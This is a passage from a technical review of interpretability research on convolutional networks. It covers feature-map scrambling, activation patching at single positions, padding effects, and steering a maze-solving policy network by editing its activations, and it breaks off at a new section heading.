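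The strides they list imply a feature map of 28 × 28 cells between the two networks, with neighbouring cells 8 pixels apart in the image. If the base network's receptive field is 11 pixels wide, each cell describes a patch of that width, and the follow-up network widens the receptive field to 235 pixels, enough to cover the image. The researchers compared several conditions, each addressing a different explanation of the results.

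| Condition | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Follow-up with 1 × 1 filters, cells in place | Extra layers improve accuracy even if they cannot combine positions |
| Follow-up with 3 × 3 filters, trained with one fixed permutation | Extra weights, or combining parts regardless of layout, improve accuracy |
| Follow-up trained with cells in place, random permutation at test | The network has learned to ignore the layout |
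| Follow-up trained with cells in place, only neighbouring cells shuffled at test | Any shuffling disrupts the network, whatever happens to the overall layout |

When the cells were left in place, adding the 3 × 3 follow-up network raised accuracy a lot on sketches if the base network had a small receptive field, but only a little on ImageNet and the Animals photographs. The 1 × 1 version raised accuracy slightly on all three datasets. Its filters process each cell separately, so the 3 × 3 network's larger gain on sketches must come from combining information across positions.

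That information could be just which parts occur together. The fixed permutation tests this possibility. The follow-up network has the same filters and can still combine cells from the whole map, but neighbours in the permuted map come from unrelated places, and each filter has to work at every position. With permuted maps, the follow-up network gave no improvement on ImageNet or Animals and a smaller one on sketches for the 11-pixel and 23-pixel base networks. The difference can't be due to unfamiliar maps, because the network trained on permuted maps from the start. Layout therefore accounts for only part of the gain on sketches.

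"Layout" has a broad meaning here, because the permutation also separates parts that were close together. A network that relied on an eye being near a beak, on either side of it, would therefore lose accuracy too. A fixed permutation destroys no information, and a classifier with separate weights for every position could in principle learn to undo it. The result therefore shows what convolutional layers can readily use rather than what the map contains.

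Shuffling feature-map cells at random during testing had a weak effect on the Animals photographs, an intermediate effect on ImageNet and a very strong effect on sketches. The difference between Animals and ImageNet shows that the effect depends on more than whether the images are drawings or photographs. Base networks with small receptive fields were affected most. A cell with a larger receptive field, such as one covering 95 pixels, encodes how smaller parts within that region fit together, and shuffling whole cells does not change those relations.

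When the researchers shuffled only neighbouring cells, accuracy fell much less. They conclude that the damage comes from disrupting the global layout, not from shuffling itself. This control is convincing for the 11-pixel base network, where the receptive fields of neighbouring cells overlap by only 3 pixels in width. With a 47-pixel base network the overlap is 39 pixels, so swapping neighbours barely changes the map and shows little about how the network would react to an unusual map.

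### Which classes depend on arrangement

To compare classes, Farahat and colleagues define the scrambling ratio. It uses the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of images given a label that deserve it) with recall R (the share of images of a class that receive its label):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

scrambling ratio = F1 with cells permuted at test / F1 with cells in place

A ratio near 1 means that permuting the cells hardly affects the F1 score for the class. The researchers included only classes with an F1 score above 0.75 before scrambling, since a low starting score would make the ratio unstable. With the 11-pixel base network, the ratios ranged from 0.05 to 0.91 on ImageNet and from 0.61 to 0.96 on Animals. A class that starts at 0.80 would fall to 0.04 at a ratio of 0.05 and to 0.73 at a ratio of 0.91.

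Zebra, brain coral and rapeseed were among the least sensitive ImageNet classes, and water tower, electric locomotive and horse cart were among the most sensitive. A small patch of stripes is good evidence of a zebra wherever it appears, but a water tower consists of struts, curves and plain surfaces that many other structures share. Farahat and colleagues note that a small shape, such as a dog's nose, can also identify a class regardless of the layout, so the ranking does not simply separate texture from shape.

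The range is wider on ImageNet partly because it has more classes. The highest and lowest values among up to 1,000 classes will usually lie further apart than those among 50, and the same loss of evidence causes more errors when there are more classes to confuse. The high minimum on Animals is more informative, because every animal class in the comparison kept at least 61 per cent of its score without the original arrangement of its 11-pixel features.

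If sensitive classes depend on relations between small parts, they should benefit most from a receptive field large enough to span those parts. On the 20 most sensitive classes, the network with a 227-pixel receptive field did significantly better than all the smaller ones, including the 95-pixel network. On the 20 least sensitive, it had no significant advantage over the 95-pixel network. Adding the follow-up network also significantly improved performance on the most sensitive classes for all four smaller base networks, but on the least sensitive classes only for the 11-pixel and 23-pixel ones. These comparisons involve no permuted maps, so they support the view that the ratio reflects more than a response to unusual input. Classes that were highly sensitive when the base network had a small receptive field were much less sensitive when it had a large one, while the zebra-like classes were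 insensitive with every base network.

### Arrangement up to an intermediate scale

Farahat and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks use the arrangement of small features to build larger ones, but only up to an intermediate size. They found no evidence that the networks represent an object's global shape. They attribute this to a trade-off between how specific a feature is to a class and how common it is within that class. Small features occur in too many classes, as the tests with minimal crops suggested. A complete outline of a horse identifies the class almost with certainty, but few horses match any one outline. Features of intermediate size, such as a head in profile, are both fairly specific and fairly common.

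The experiments give stronger evidence that the networks use arrangement than they give for this upper limit. Each base network learned to classify images by averaging its cells, which favours features that are useful wherever they occur. It may have discarded details that would help to relate distant parts, and the follow-up network could not recover them because the base network's weights were frozen. A network trained as a whole might use arrangement over longer distances. The limit also depends on the task, since naming an object may never require its complete outline.

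The scrambled networks consist of two separately trained parts, so they show what convolutional layers can learn but do not directly test an ordinary classifier. A comparison of activations provides indirect evidence about ordinary classifiers. Adding the follow-up network made small-field networks represent images more like the 227-pixel network, an ordinary network trained as a whole, and the change was largest for sketches. This would be expected if the ordinary network also combined small features, but two networks can represent images similarly for other reasons.

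### Training with shuffled maps

Fan, Xian and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing the Dependency of ConvNets on Spatial Information*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that later layers don't need spatial information. They shuffled the input to chosen layers of VGG-16 and ResNet-50, mostly on CIFAR-100, a set of images 32 pixels wide in 100 classes. They changed the order on every pass so that the network could not memorise it.

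In nearly all the experiments, the networks were trained from scratch with the shuffling in place. One set of results compares this with shuffling an ordinary network only at test time. The figures, in per cent, are for VGG-16 with the last four of its 13 convolutional layers shuffled.

| During training | At test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| In place | In place | 74.10 |
| Shuffled | Shuffled | 74.07 |
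| Shuffled | In place | 73.74 |
| In place | Shuffled | 23.49 |

A network trained with shuffled maps has to classify the images another way, for instance by relying more on its early layers. Its accuracy of 74.07 per cent shows that these images can be classified just as well without the order of the late cells. This result does not show whether an ordinary VGG-16 ignores the order, because the ordinary network never had to do without it. In fact, the ordinary network lost two thirds of its accuracy when the order changed. Fan and colleagues see their results as strengthening the claim that convolutional networks are to some extent intrinsically invariant to spatial relationships, but this fits poorly with the last row of the table.

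That row is also not clear evidence that the ordinary network uses arrangement, because Fan and colleagues permuted each channel independently, whereas Farahat and colleagues moved whole cells. In the toy bicycle classifier, independent permutation could put the wheel value of 4 from the bottom left in the same cell as the frame value of 2 from the top left, a combination no cell had before. Independent permutation therefore destroys both the arrangement of the cells and the combinations of features within them, and Fan and colleagues applied it at four successive layers.

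The networks tolerated shuffling in surprisingly many layers. VGG-16 still reached 71.44 per cent accuracy with its last seven layers shuffled in training and at test, and 57.05 per cent with the last ten. Shuffling a single layer had much the same effect as shuffling that layer and all later ones. ResNet-50 lost 2.48 points with about half of its layers shuffled. Replacing the later layers with global average pooling and fully connected layers, which removes positional information without adding randomness, gave similar results.

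Receptive fields help explain where the tolerance ends. By the formula given earlier, the sixth layer of a standard VGG-16 has a receptive field of 32 pixels, the width of a CIFAR-100 image. Shuffling the last seven layers therefore disturbs cells that may already encode much of the object, including how its parts fit together. Shuffling the last ten layers disturbs features only 10 pixels wide, and accuracy falls by 17 points. The last three layers work on a grid of just 2 × 2 cells, so they have little arrangement to destroy. Taking receptive fields and grid size into account makes the results much more compatible with those of Farahat and colleagues, who also found the greatest sensitivity where the cells were small relative to the image.

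In another experiment, Fan and colleagues shuffled positions only within small squares of a feature map. In early layers, accuracy fell quickly as the squares grew, but in layers 8 to 14 of ResNet-50, accuracy was similar whether the squares were two, four or eight positions wide. So arrangement at the scale of small features helps even on this task.

On full-sized ImageNet photographs, the evidence covers much less of the network. Fan and colleagues shuffled the last 8 per cent of VGG-16, 6 per cent of ResNet-50 and 2 per cent of ResNet-152, which is one convolutional layer in VGG-16 and one residual module in each ResNet. Accuracy rose by 0.55 points in VGG-16 and fell by 0.79 points in ResNet-50 and 1.02 points in ResNet-152. The pooling version replaced the last 10 per cent of ResNet-152, and accuracy fell by 0.73 points.

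The result is different when the task requires locating objects. Fan and colleagues trained a network to draw boxes around objects, and shuffling the last layer of its feature extractor reduced mean average precision from 50 to 34 per cent. Mistakes in placing the boxes doubled, from 14.2 to 28.4 per cent of predictions, but the share of predictions with the right class hardly changed. The network still placed many boxes correctly, perhaps because the values in the cells retained some information about position.

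Networks can adapt during training to random spatial filters. Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing*, left the filters that combine positions at their random initial values and trained only the weights that combine channels. ResNets and a newer design, ConvMixer, still classified images nearly as well as usual. The networks therefore did not need to learn their spatial filters, but they may still have relied on arrangement, because random filters also combine neighbouring cells.

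### Feature maps that the network has never met

When an experimenter shuffles an ordinary network's feature maps only at test time, its later layers may receive maps unlike any in training. Accuracy can then fall simply because the maps are unfamiliar. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common methods of changing a network's activations often push them outside their natural range.

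Their simplest proof applies directly to permuting channels independently. Suppose a cell has two channels, and its natural values fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Both (r, 0) and (0, r) lie on its edge. Taking the first value from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is √2 · r from the centre and so outside the disc. Moving whole cells keeps each cell's combination of values natural, but the next 3 × 3 filter still covers nine cells that may never occur together.

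Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless departures, which don't affect the later layers, from "pernicious" ones, which activate pathways that natural inputs don't. For example, a filter that detects window corners might respond to two unrelated edges that the shuffle placed side by side, adding evidence for the wrong class. Accuracy would then fall because the network is sensitive to false combinations, even if the correct layout contributed little on ordinary images.

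Feature maps scrambled only at test are unlike those the later layers received in training, and this unfamiliarity is more likely to lower accuracy than to raise it. A small loss is therefore good evidence that the network doesn't depend on the order of the cells. A large loss could come from the unfamiliarity alone, so it needs a control, such as training with the same kind of scrambling.

However, a small loss is uninformative if the shuffle could not have changed the output. As derived earlier, permuting the cells immediately before global average pooling never changes it. The same holds if only 1 × 1 filters separate the shuffle from the pooling, provided that the shuffle moves each cell as a whole. Shuffling a feature map of one cell also does nothing. For this reason, Fan and colleagues had to reduce ResNet's downsampling so that its last feature map had 4 × 4 cells instead of one.

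### When the cells themselves record the layout

Recent studies apply the same method to models that answer questions about images. In these models, a vision encoder converts the image into vectors called tokens, one for each cell of a grid, and a language model processes them as a sequence. In *Beyond Semantics*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) shuffled the tokens in LLaVA 1.5 before they reached the language model. LLaVA 1.5 had not been trained with shuffling, but its accuracy on four benchmarks fell by only 0.2 to 2.74 points. The researchers conclude that the model treats an image largely as a "bag of tokens".

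Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, found evidence in five other models that weakens this conclusion. They trained linear classifiers on object tokens, and these predicted the objects' order in new images almost perfectly. Even background tokens contained information about the position of nearby objects. Strengthening this information corrected up to 55 per cent of the models' errors about spatial relations in natural photographs, so the models do use it. If every token contains information about the layout, shuffling the tokens does not remove that information, and a model can pass the test while relying on arrangement.

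The same problem affects ordinary convolutional classifiers, whose late cells can depend on most of the image. Farahat and colleagues largely avoid it with their smallest base network, where each cell depends only on an 11-pixel patch and so cannot encode the position of anything outside it. Only cells at the border, where the network adds padding, could reveal their absolute position.

Averages can also hide effects. Qiao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *TIVS*, shuffled the tokens of a small model, TinyLLaVA, on 192 yes-or-no questions about 32 images. On average, 4.69 per cent of the answers changed, or about nine questions, but mean accuracy changed by only 0.17 points because nearly as many wrong answers became right as right answers became wrong. The sample is small, but any test that reports only accuracy can miss such changes, and counting the predictions that change is a more sensitive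 measure.

The best safeguard is a task that a model can solve only by using arrangement. Li and Su (2026) built such a task in *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning*. They had first tested models that classify microscope slides of tissue from the features of many small patches, keeping the features fixed and permuting the patches' coordinates. Performance barely changed for several models, including TransMIL, a transformer meant to take account of context, even though the tumour types in the test differ partly in how their cells are arranged.

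In the artificial version, every example contained 45 even handwritten digits and one each of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The model had to tell whether the five odd digits formed a tight cluster. TransMIL scored 0.532, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, though it scored 0.995 when it only had to detect a 9. Li and Su first trained one part of their model on the patch features alone, then froze it and trained a second part to use the coordinates. The model scored 0.987 on the cluster task, but only 0.684 when they trained both parts together. They argue that the easier evidence from the patches reduces the error early in training and leaves little signal for learning arrangement. This explanation fits the tissue slides better than the digits, because the mix of digits is the same in both classes and so provides no easier evidence.

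## Ablating and swapping single positions in image classifiers

Feature scrambling moves every cell at once, so it can't show which part needed to be where. An experimenter can instead change one cell, or a few, and leave the rest of the feature map as the network computed it. This per-location intervention can test a specific claim, for example that a bicycle classifier responds more to a wheel below the frame than to the same wheel above it.

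### Four ways to change an activation

Let h_c(p) be the activation of channel c at cell p. An experimenter can set it to zero, set it to a mean, replace it with a value from another image, or move it to another cell. The table applies each change to the toy bicycle classifier, which averages its four cells and gives a logit of 2.25. The target is the wheel value of 4 at the bottom left. (The mean of 2 and the other image's value of 1 are invented.)

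| Intervention | What stays fixed | New logit |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | all other activations | 1.25 |
| Set to the mean for that cell over many images, 2 | all other activations, and the typical level at that cell | 1.75 |
| Replace with the value at the same cell in another image, 1 | all other activations, and the position | 1.50 |
| Exchange with the wheel value at the top left, 0 | all the values in the channel, but not their positions | 2.25 |

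Zeroing, averaging and replacing all lower the logit, even though this classifier ignores arrangement completely, because they change the evidence at a cell. Only the exchange tests whether the location of that evidence matters, and here it correctly leaves the logit unchanged.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, gives a general definition of activation patching that covers the first three changes and extends easily to the fourth. If S is the set of activations to change, h̃ the values to put there, and M a measure of the output such as a class logit, the effect on input x is

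s = M(f(x)) − M(f(x with S set to h̃))

Zeroing the wheel value in the toy classifier gives s = 2.25 − 1.25 = 1. Most researchers take h̃ from the network's run on another input. This is also called an interchange intervention, resample ablation or causal tracing (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*).

### Searching for the cells that change a decision

In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) used an early form of activation patching by position to explain why a network assigned a photograph to one class rather than another, such as one bird species rather than a similar one. Their method looks for the smallest number of cells to copy from a photograph of the other class to change the network's classification.

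They split the network into early layers f, which produce a feature map, and later layers g, which turn the map into class scores. For a query image I and a second image I′, the edited map is

f(I\*) = (1 − a) ∘ f(I) + a ∘ P f(I′)

Here a has a 1 for each cell to overwrite and a 0 for each cell to keep, and ∘ multiplies every channel of a cell by that cell's entry in a. The matrix P rearranges the cells of the second image, which determines which cell is copied into each overwritten position. If P leaves the cells in order, this is ordinary patching at matching positions. Otherwise it can copy the contents of one position into a different one.

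Trying every combination of edits would take far too long, so the search is greedy:

1. Compute the feature maps of both images once.
2. For every pair of a query cell and a cell of the second image, copy the second cell's vector over the first and run the later layers.
3. Keep the copy that gives the second class the highest log-probability.
4. Repeat with the remaining cells until the network prefers the second class.

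On a 7 × 7 map, each round needs about 49 × 49 = 2,401 runs of the later layers. Doubling the map's width and height would multiply this by 16. Goyal and colleagues also tried a version that needs less computation, which replaces the yes-or-no choices in a and P with adjustable weights and improves them by gradient descent. It found the same solution as the full search for 80 per cent of the bird images.

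All the networks had fully connected layers after the last feature map, where the researchers made the edits.

| Images | Network's accuracy | Cells in the map | Average edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.4% | 16 | 2.67 |
| Sanskrit characters | 66.8% | 16 | 1.46 |
| Birds, second species chosen at random | 79.4% | 49 | 7.4 |
| Birds, second species similar to the first | 79.4% | 49 | 5.3 |

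The number for Sanskrit may be low partly because the classifier was less certain, which makes its decisions easier to overturn. In one digit example, copying a vertical stroke into an empty area moved the network's answer towards "4". For birds, 97 per cent of the chosen regions lay on the bird. But the removed cell and its replacement showed the same body part only 20 per cent of the time, and in one case the search replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs.

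### Making the parts match

An explanation that exchanges a head for legs is of little use to someone learning to identify birds. Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, corrected this fault by rewarding copies between matching parts. They used a second network, trained on images without labels, to compute a vector e for each cell. The likelihood that cell i of the query shows the same part as cell j of the other image is

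L(i, j) = exp(eᵢ · e′ⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢ · e′ₖ / τ)

with τ = 0.1. The search then maximises the log-probability of the second class plus 0.4 times the logarithm of L. The bird classifier's own features worked poorly for this purpose, apparently because they separate one kind of beak from another instead of grouping beaks together.

Vandenhende and colleagues also let the search draw on several images of the second species. The results for VGG-16 on the same collection of bird images were as follows.

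| Search | Same body part in both cells | Average edits |
|---|---|---|
| Method of Goyal and colleagues | 8.3% | 5.5 |
| With the matching term | 22.0% | 6.8 |
| With several images to copy from | 13.8% | 3.5 |
| With both, testing only the most similar tenth of cell pairs | 35.3% | 3.9 |

The percentages understate how well the parts match, because the annotations mark each body part with a single point. If a wing covers two cells and the search chooses the one without the point, the copy doesn't count as a match.

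The matching term alone increased the number of edits from 5.5 to 6.8. Any additional requirement tends to exclude the most effective copies, so the number would probably rise whether or not the network used arrangement. The increase therefore doesn't show that the classifier is unaffected by a head where a wing should be. The original search also picks the most effective of some 2,401 copies, and may succeed by finding an unnatural combination to which the later layers happen to respond strongly.

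### Turning the search into a test of arrangement

Neither study compares the same vector at a right and a wrong cell, but the full search already calculates nearly everything needed to do so. For each vector from the second image, it computes the network's output with that vector at every cell of the query, then keeps only the best result. Saving the other results too would give a map of how the vector's effect depends on its position.

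These outputs need one correction, because each paste also overwrites whatever was at the cell. Pasting a wheel over a saddle removes a saddle, while pasting it over sky removes nothing useful. Let v be the vector for the part and u a vector from plain background. The experimenter first replaces the query's own copy of the part with background, then calculates for each cell p

D(p) = z(v at p) − z(u at p)

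where z is the class logit. Both terms overwrite the same contents, so D(p) measures what the part adds at p compared with background. If D is the same at the right cell and the wrong one, the part's place doesn't matter to this output.

A difference between them could still come from absolute position, so the experimenter should repeat the measurement with the object shifted by a whole number of cells. The cell with the highest D should move with the object only if the network uses relative arrangement.

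The expected result would be clearer in a task where position determines the answer. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses such a task, with images of four handwritten digits in a 2 × 2 grid. The top-left digit indicates which of the others is the answer: 0 to 3 means the top right, 4 to 6 the bottom left, and 7 to 9 the bottom right. Swapping two digits can therefore change the answer even though the image contains the same four digits.

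Geiger and colleagues trained a ResNet on both images and swaps of its internal activations, using the task's rule to determine the correct output for each swap. Their work shows how to teach a network a known structure, but it doesn't show whether an ordinary classifier has that structure. Swaps can also reveal departures from the rule that testing every input misses. In their simplest example, a tiny network that had to output "true" only when both inputs were true was right on all four possible input pairs, but matched the rule's output on only 26 of 32 internal swaps.

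### Choosing a layer where place can matter

As derived earlier, global average pooling followed by a linear classifier makes the logit an average of separate cell scores. With N cells and class weights w, pasting at the last feature map therefore gives

D(p) = w · (v − u) / N

The cell p does not appear on the right-hand side, so the test cannot detect any effect of arrangement at this layer. In the toy classifier, replacing a blank cell with a wheel vector of (4, 0) raises the logit by exactly 1, whichever of the four cells is replaced.

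If a network flattens its last feature map and applies a single linear layer, D(p) = w_p · (v − u), where w_p holds the weights for cell p. The test can then detect whether the network uses absolute position at this stage, but not whether it uses relative arrangement. VGG-16 has several fully connected layers with nonlinearities between them, so D(p) can also depend on the other cells, and the test can detect the use of relative arrangement at the last feature map.

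For a pooled network, the experimenter has to paste earlier, before at least one layer that combines neighbouring cells. Vandenhende and colleagues mostly edited ResNet-50 after the first of the three blocks in its last stage. Two 3 × 3 layers remain, so a change to one cell can affect a 5 × 5 region of the final map. Two cells more than four steps apart never contribute to the same final cell, so a test here can't detect an interaction between them. Pasting at an earlier layer would let the test detect interactions over longer distances.

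The same fact may explain a result that Vandenhende and colleagues attribute to receptive fields. When they moved the edits from the end of the last stage to the end of its first block, the average number of edits fell from 8.0 to 3.2. They reason that cells with smaller receptive fields locate parts more precisely. But only pooling and a linear classifier follow the last stage, so each edit there changes only one of the 49 cells that are averaged. An edit made two blocks earlier can change up to 25 of them. Both effects would reduce the number of edits.

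### Recent work on single positions

Researchers have moved individual activations in a maze-solving network, but rarely in image classifiers. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) notes that work on vision models has historically traced circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour, through neurons, channels or features. But *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines a circuit as part of the network's computation graph and lets the user decide what each node stands for, so a node could be a single cell.

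*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) comes close to analyzing ResNet-50 position by position. It uses gradients to estimate how much each activation contributes to the highest logit, and finds that these contributions are concentrated in fewer places than the activations. But it then sums the contributions within each channel, which discards their positions, and it doesn't move any activations.

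A closer example comes from models that answer questions about charts. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) copied the activations for the rows and columns containing a chart's dots into the model's run on another chart. Each activation went to the same row and column it came from, so the procedure can show where the model stores information about the dots, but not whether that information would work equally well elsewhere. The image encoders are also transformers, not convolutional networks.

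### Parts that survive in neighbouring cells

Overwriting the cell that covers a bird's head seldom removes the head from the feature map. Cells in VGG-16's last map are 32 pixels apart, but their receptive fields are 212 pixels wide, so those of neighbouring cells overlap by 85 per cent of their width. Only a narrower part of each field substantially influences its cell, but several cells may still encode the same head. Ablating one of them can therefore have little effect even if the head is essential to the classification. In a paste test, which moves the head's cell to another position, cells next to the old position may still encode the head, so the map may contain two heads.

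*DropBlock* (Ghiasi, Lin and Le, 2018) addresses this problem in training. Dropout sets random activations to zero so that a network doesn't rely too much on any of them, but in a convolutional layer the neighbouring cells still pass on much of the missing information. DropBlock therefore zeroes square blocks of neighbouring cells. ResNet-50 reached 78.13 per cent accuracy on ImageNet with blocks, 76.80 per cent with ordinary dropout and 76.51 per cent with neither. These results are indirect evidence that neighbouring cells carry overlapping information, because they measure the benefit to training and not how much information each method removes.

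For a test of arrangement, the corresponding remedy is to move a block large enough to cover the whole part, or to work at a layer with small receptive fields, as in the 11-pixel base network of Farahat and colleagues.

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, offer a more thorough way to remove the original part. Their layer masking hides a region of the image at every layer:

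1. Before each convolution, fill the hidden cells next to the visible region with averages of their neighbours, so that no sharp edge forms.
2. Apply the convolution.
3. Treat an output cell as hidden only if its whole window was hidden.
4. At the final pooling, average over the visible cells only.

Layer masking stops information from the hidden pixels from reaching the later layers, even through neighbouring cells. With up to half of each image's 16-pixel squares hidden by this method, ResNet-50 kept more than 70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. An experimenter could use layer masking to hide a part, then paste that part's vector at the correct and incorrect cells.

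### Borders and zeros

The paste test assumes that cells differ only in how they relate to the rest of the object. Padding with zeros breaks this assumption for cells near the border. In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) examined a traffic-light detector that missed a clearly visible light one video frame after finding it. When they gave the network an all-zero input, its feature maps showed lines along the borders that spread inwards in deeper layers. A traffic light in the affected band received a score of only 7 per cent, but shifting the image up or down made the same light detectable.

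The borders also differ from one another. When a standard ResNet reduces the resolution of a 224-pixel image, its filters reach the padding at the top and left but not at the bottom and right. Images 225 pixels wide avoid this. Retraining ResNet-50 on such images, with no added picture content, made its filters more symmetrical and raised accuracy from 75.65 to 76.01 per cent.

A wrong cell near the border could therefore give a different output from a right cell in the middle, even if the network ignored arrangement. Avoiding the border isn't always possible. With two 3 × 3 layers remaining on a 7 × 7 map, only the nine central cells of the final map have windows free of padding, and even an edit to the middle cell affects 16 cells whose windows include padding. The better control is again to shift the object, this time so that the wrong cell becomes the right one for the part.

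Replacing the zeros with a mirror image of the map's edge made the traffic-light detector's scores much more even, but it does not guarantee that a network ignores position. In Islam and colleagues' grid experiment, networks with mirrored or repeated borders also located the small photograph every time.

Zeroing a line or block of cells, even in the middle of a map, may add a false border as well as remove a part. In *Padding Aware Neurons*, Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023) identified filters that respond distinctively to the padded border, about 2 per cent of the filters they examined in ResNet-50 and two other networks. They warn that a row or column of zeros anywhere in the input will activate these filters. Changing the padding for only the 81 such filters in ResNet-50 shifted the average probability of some classes by up to 10 per cent, whereas changing it for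 81 others had little effect on most classes. Few predictions changed, even among the most affected images.

Blacking out pieces of the image itself causes a similar problem. According to *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), convolutional networks seem to base some predictions on the pattern of the mask instead of what remains visible. ResNets tend to classify images with scattered black squares as "maze" or "crossword". Background vectors from real images are therefore a safer replacement than zeros.

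### States that no image produces

Pasting a cell, like feature scrambling, can create combinations of neighboring vectors that never occur in the feature map of a real image. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* uses the term "reachable space" for the set of activations that inputs can produce. A feature map in which tail vectors surround a head vector may lie outside this space.

Grant and colleagues built a small network to show how this can mislead. They took an internal state belonging to class B and added the average difference between the states of classes A and B. The network's answer changed to A, as intended, but in one of the two cases the change depended entirely on a hidden unit that was inactive for every natural input of either class. When they moved the altered state back among mixtures of natural class-A states, the unit became inactive and the effect disappeared. They also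 showed that an unnatural state can seem harmless in one context and change the answer in another.

Makelov and colleagues describe a related error that arises when researchers patch only one direction of an activation vector. Suppose two images give activations (1, 0) and (0, 0), and only the second number can affect the output. Patching the first image's component along the diagonal into the second image turns (0, 0) into (0.5, 0.5). The output may now change because the second number is 0.5, although it was zero in both images. Copying whole cells avoids this error because each number then comes from a real image. The evidence in both studies comes from language models and small artificial networks, so it is unclear how often such errors affect image classifiers.

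Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far altered states are from natural ones, testing them in many contexts, and checking whether they activate units that natural inputs leave inactive. For a paste test, this means using many query images and recording which units in the later layers respond. Another useful control is to paste the same part, taken from another image of the same class, into the right cell. If this lowers the score as much as pasting into the wrong cell does, the disruption caused by pasting can explain the drop.

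The experimenter can also move the part in the photograph itself and run the whole network. The edited photograph may contain visible cuts, but its activations are always ones that an image can produce. Swapping activations directly doesn't guarantee this. If both methods show the same preference for the right place, neither the cuts nor the impossible activations alone can easily explain it.

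## Editing single positions in maze, puzzle and image-generating networks

In a paste test on a classifier, an experimenter can predict only that a part will raise the score less in the wrong place than in the right one, and almost any disturbance of the feature map can also lower the score. Some other convolutional networks steer an agent across a board or determine where in a picture an object appears, so an experimenter can predict a different result for each cell. If a high value at one cell represents the location of a goal, putting a high value further left should send the agent left. A random disturbance might make the agent wander, but would seldom send it to the chosen place.

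### Redirecting an agent in a maze

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network with 15 convolutional layers that steers an agent through mazes towards cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. In test mazes the cheese could be anywhere, and the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

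About halfway through the network, the feature map has 128 channels of 16 × 16 cells, or 32,768 activations. The researchers inspected the channels visually and found 11 whose high values moved with the cheese. They replaced the activations in these channels with those from the network's run on a different maze, and checked the most likely action at the decision square, where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. Across 200 mazes, the action changed 40 per cent of the time when the second maze had its cheese in a different place, and 11 per cent of the time when the cheese was in the same place.

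This comparison controls well for disruption, because both replacements use activations from an unrelated maze and should fit the rest of the feature map about equally badly. Most of the 29-point difference must therefore come from the position of the cheese. There is no reason to expect a figure near 100 per cent, because the new position may lie along the same branch, and in some mazes the agent heads for the corner wherever the cheese is.

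Mini and colleagues got a weaker result from a second measurement. For 30 mazes, they calculated the average change in action probabilities that the replacement caused across all open squares.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect when the cheese was elsewhere, so only they are sensitive to its place. But 70 per cent of their effect remained when the cheese was in the same place, which suggests that they also carry other information. The changes are small, probably because most squares are in corridors, where the walls allow few moves.

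These replacements cover whole channels. To intervene at a single position, the researchers set one activation in one of the 11 channels to +5.5 and left the other 32,767 activations unchanged. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. In other cases the edit failed to attract the agent, much as real cheese sometimes does.

To measure the effect across whole mazes, they removed the cheese and targeted each open square in turn. If π₁, …, πₜ are the probabilities that the network gives to the t steps of the shortest route to the target, the score is

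P = (π₁ · π₂ · … · πₜ)^(1/t)

This score is a geometric mean, which makes long and short routes comparable. In mazes 13 squares wide, the mean score was 0.647 after editing one channel and 0.695 after editing one activation in each of the 11 channels, at a strength of +1.0.

A score of this size does not mean that the agent usually reaches the target. Suppose a ten-step route has nine steps with a probability of 0.95 and one fork where the correct turn has a probability of 0.02. The score is 0.65, but the agent would follow the whole route only about once in 80 attempts. The scores are therefore useful mainly for comparison with the unedited network. Editing seven of the channels raised the average score for targets at every distance from the agent's usual route to the corner. The highest scores were for targets near that route.

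Placing real cheese at the target worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other mechanisms for tracking cheese, outside the 11 channels. This is plausible because the unedited channels still indicate that there is no cheese, but the edit also imitates cheese poorly. It gives all 11 channels the same value at one cell, whereas real cheese produces different values in different channels and may affect several neighbouring cells. Copying the 11 channels from a run on the same maze with cheese at the target would distinguish between the two explanations. If the score were still lower than with real cheese, other channels would have to contribute.

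The gap matters for any test that edits only some channels. A weak effect may mean that the network does not use the feature's position, or only that the unedited channels still encode the old position.

Another experiment used all 128 channels. The researchers computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the feature map for a maze without cheese from the map for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector while the network ran often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. A vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, which is little more than one cell of the feature map. Adding the vector did not make the agent more likely to go to the cheese.

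The cheese-tracking channels encode the cheese's absolute position in the picture. The correct move also depends on the positions of the agent and the walls, since the agent may need to go left from one square and right from another to reach the same cheese. Later layers must therefore relate these positions to one another, but the maze experiments do not show how.

### Plans stored square by square

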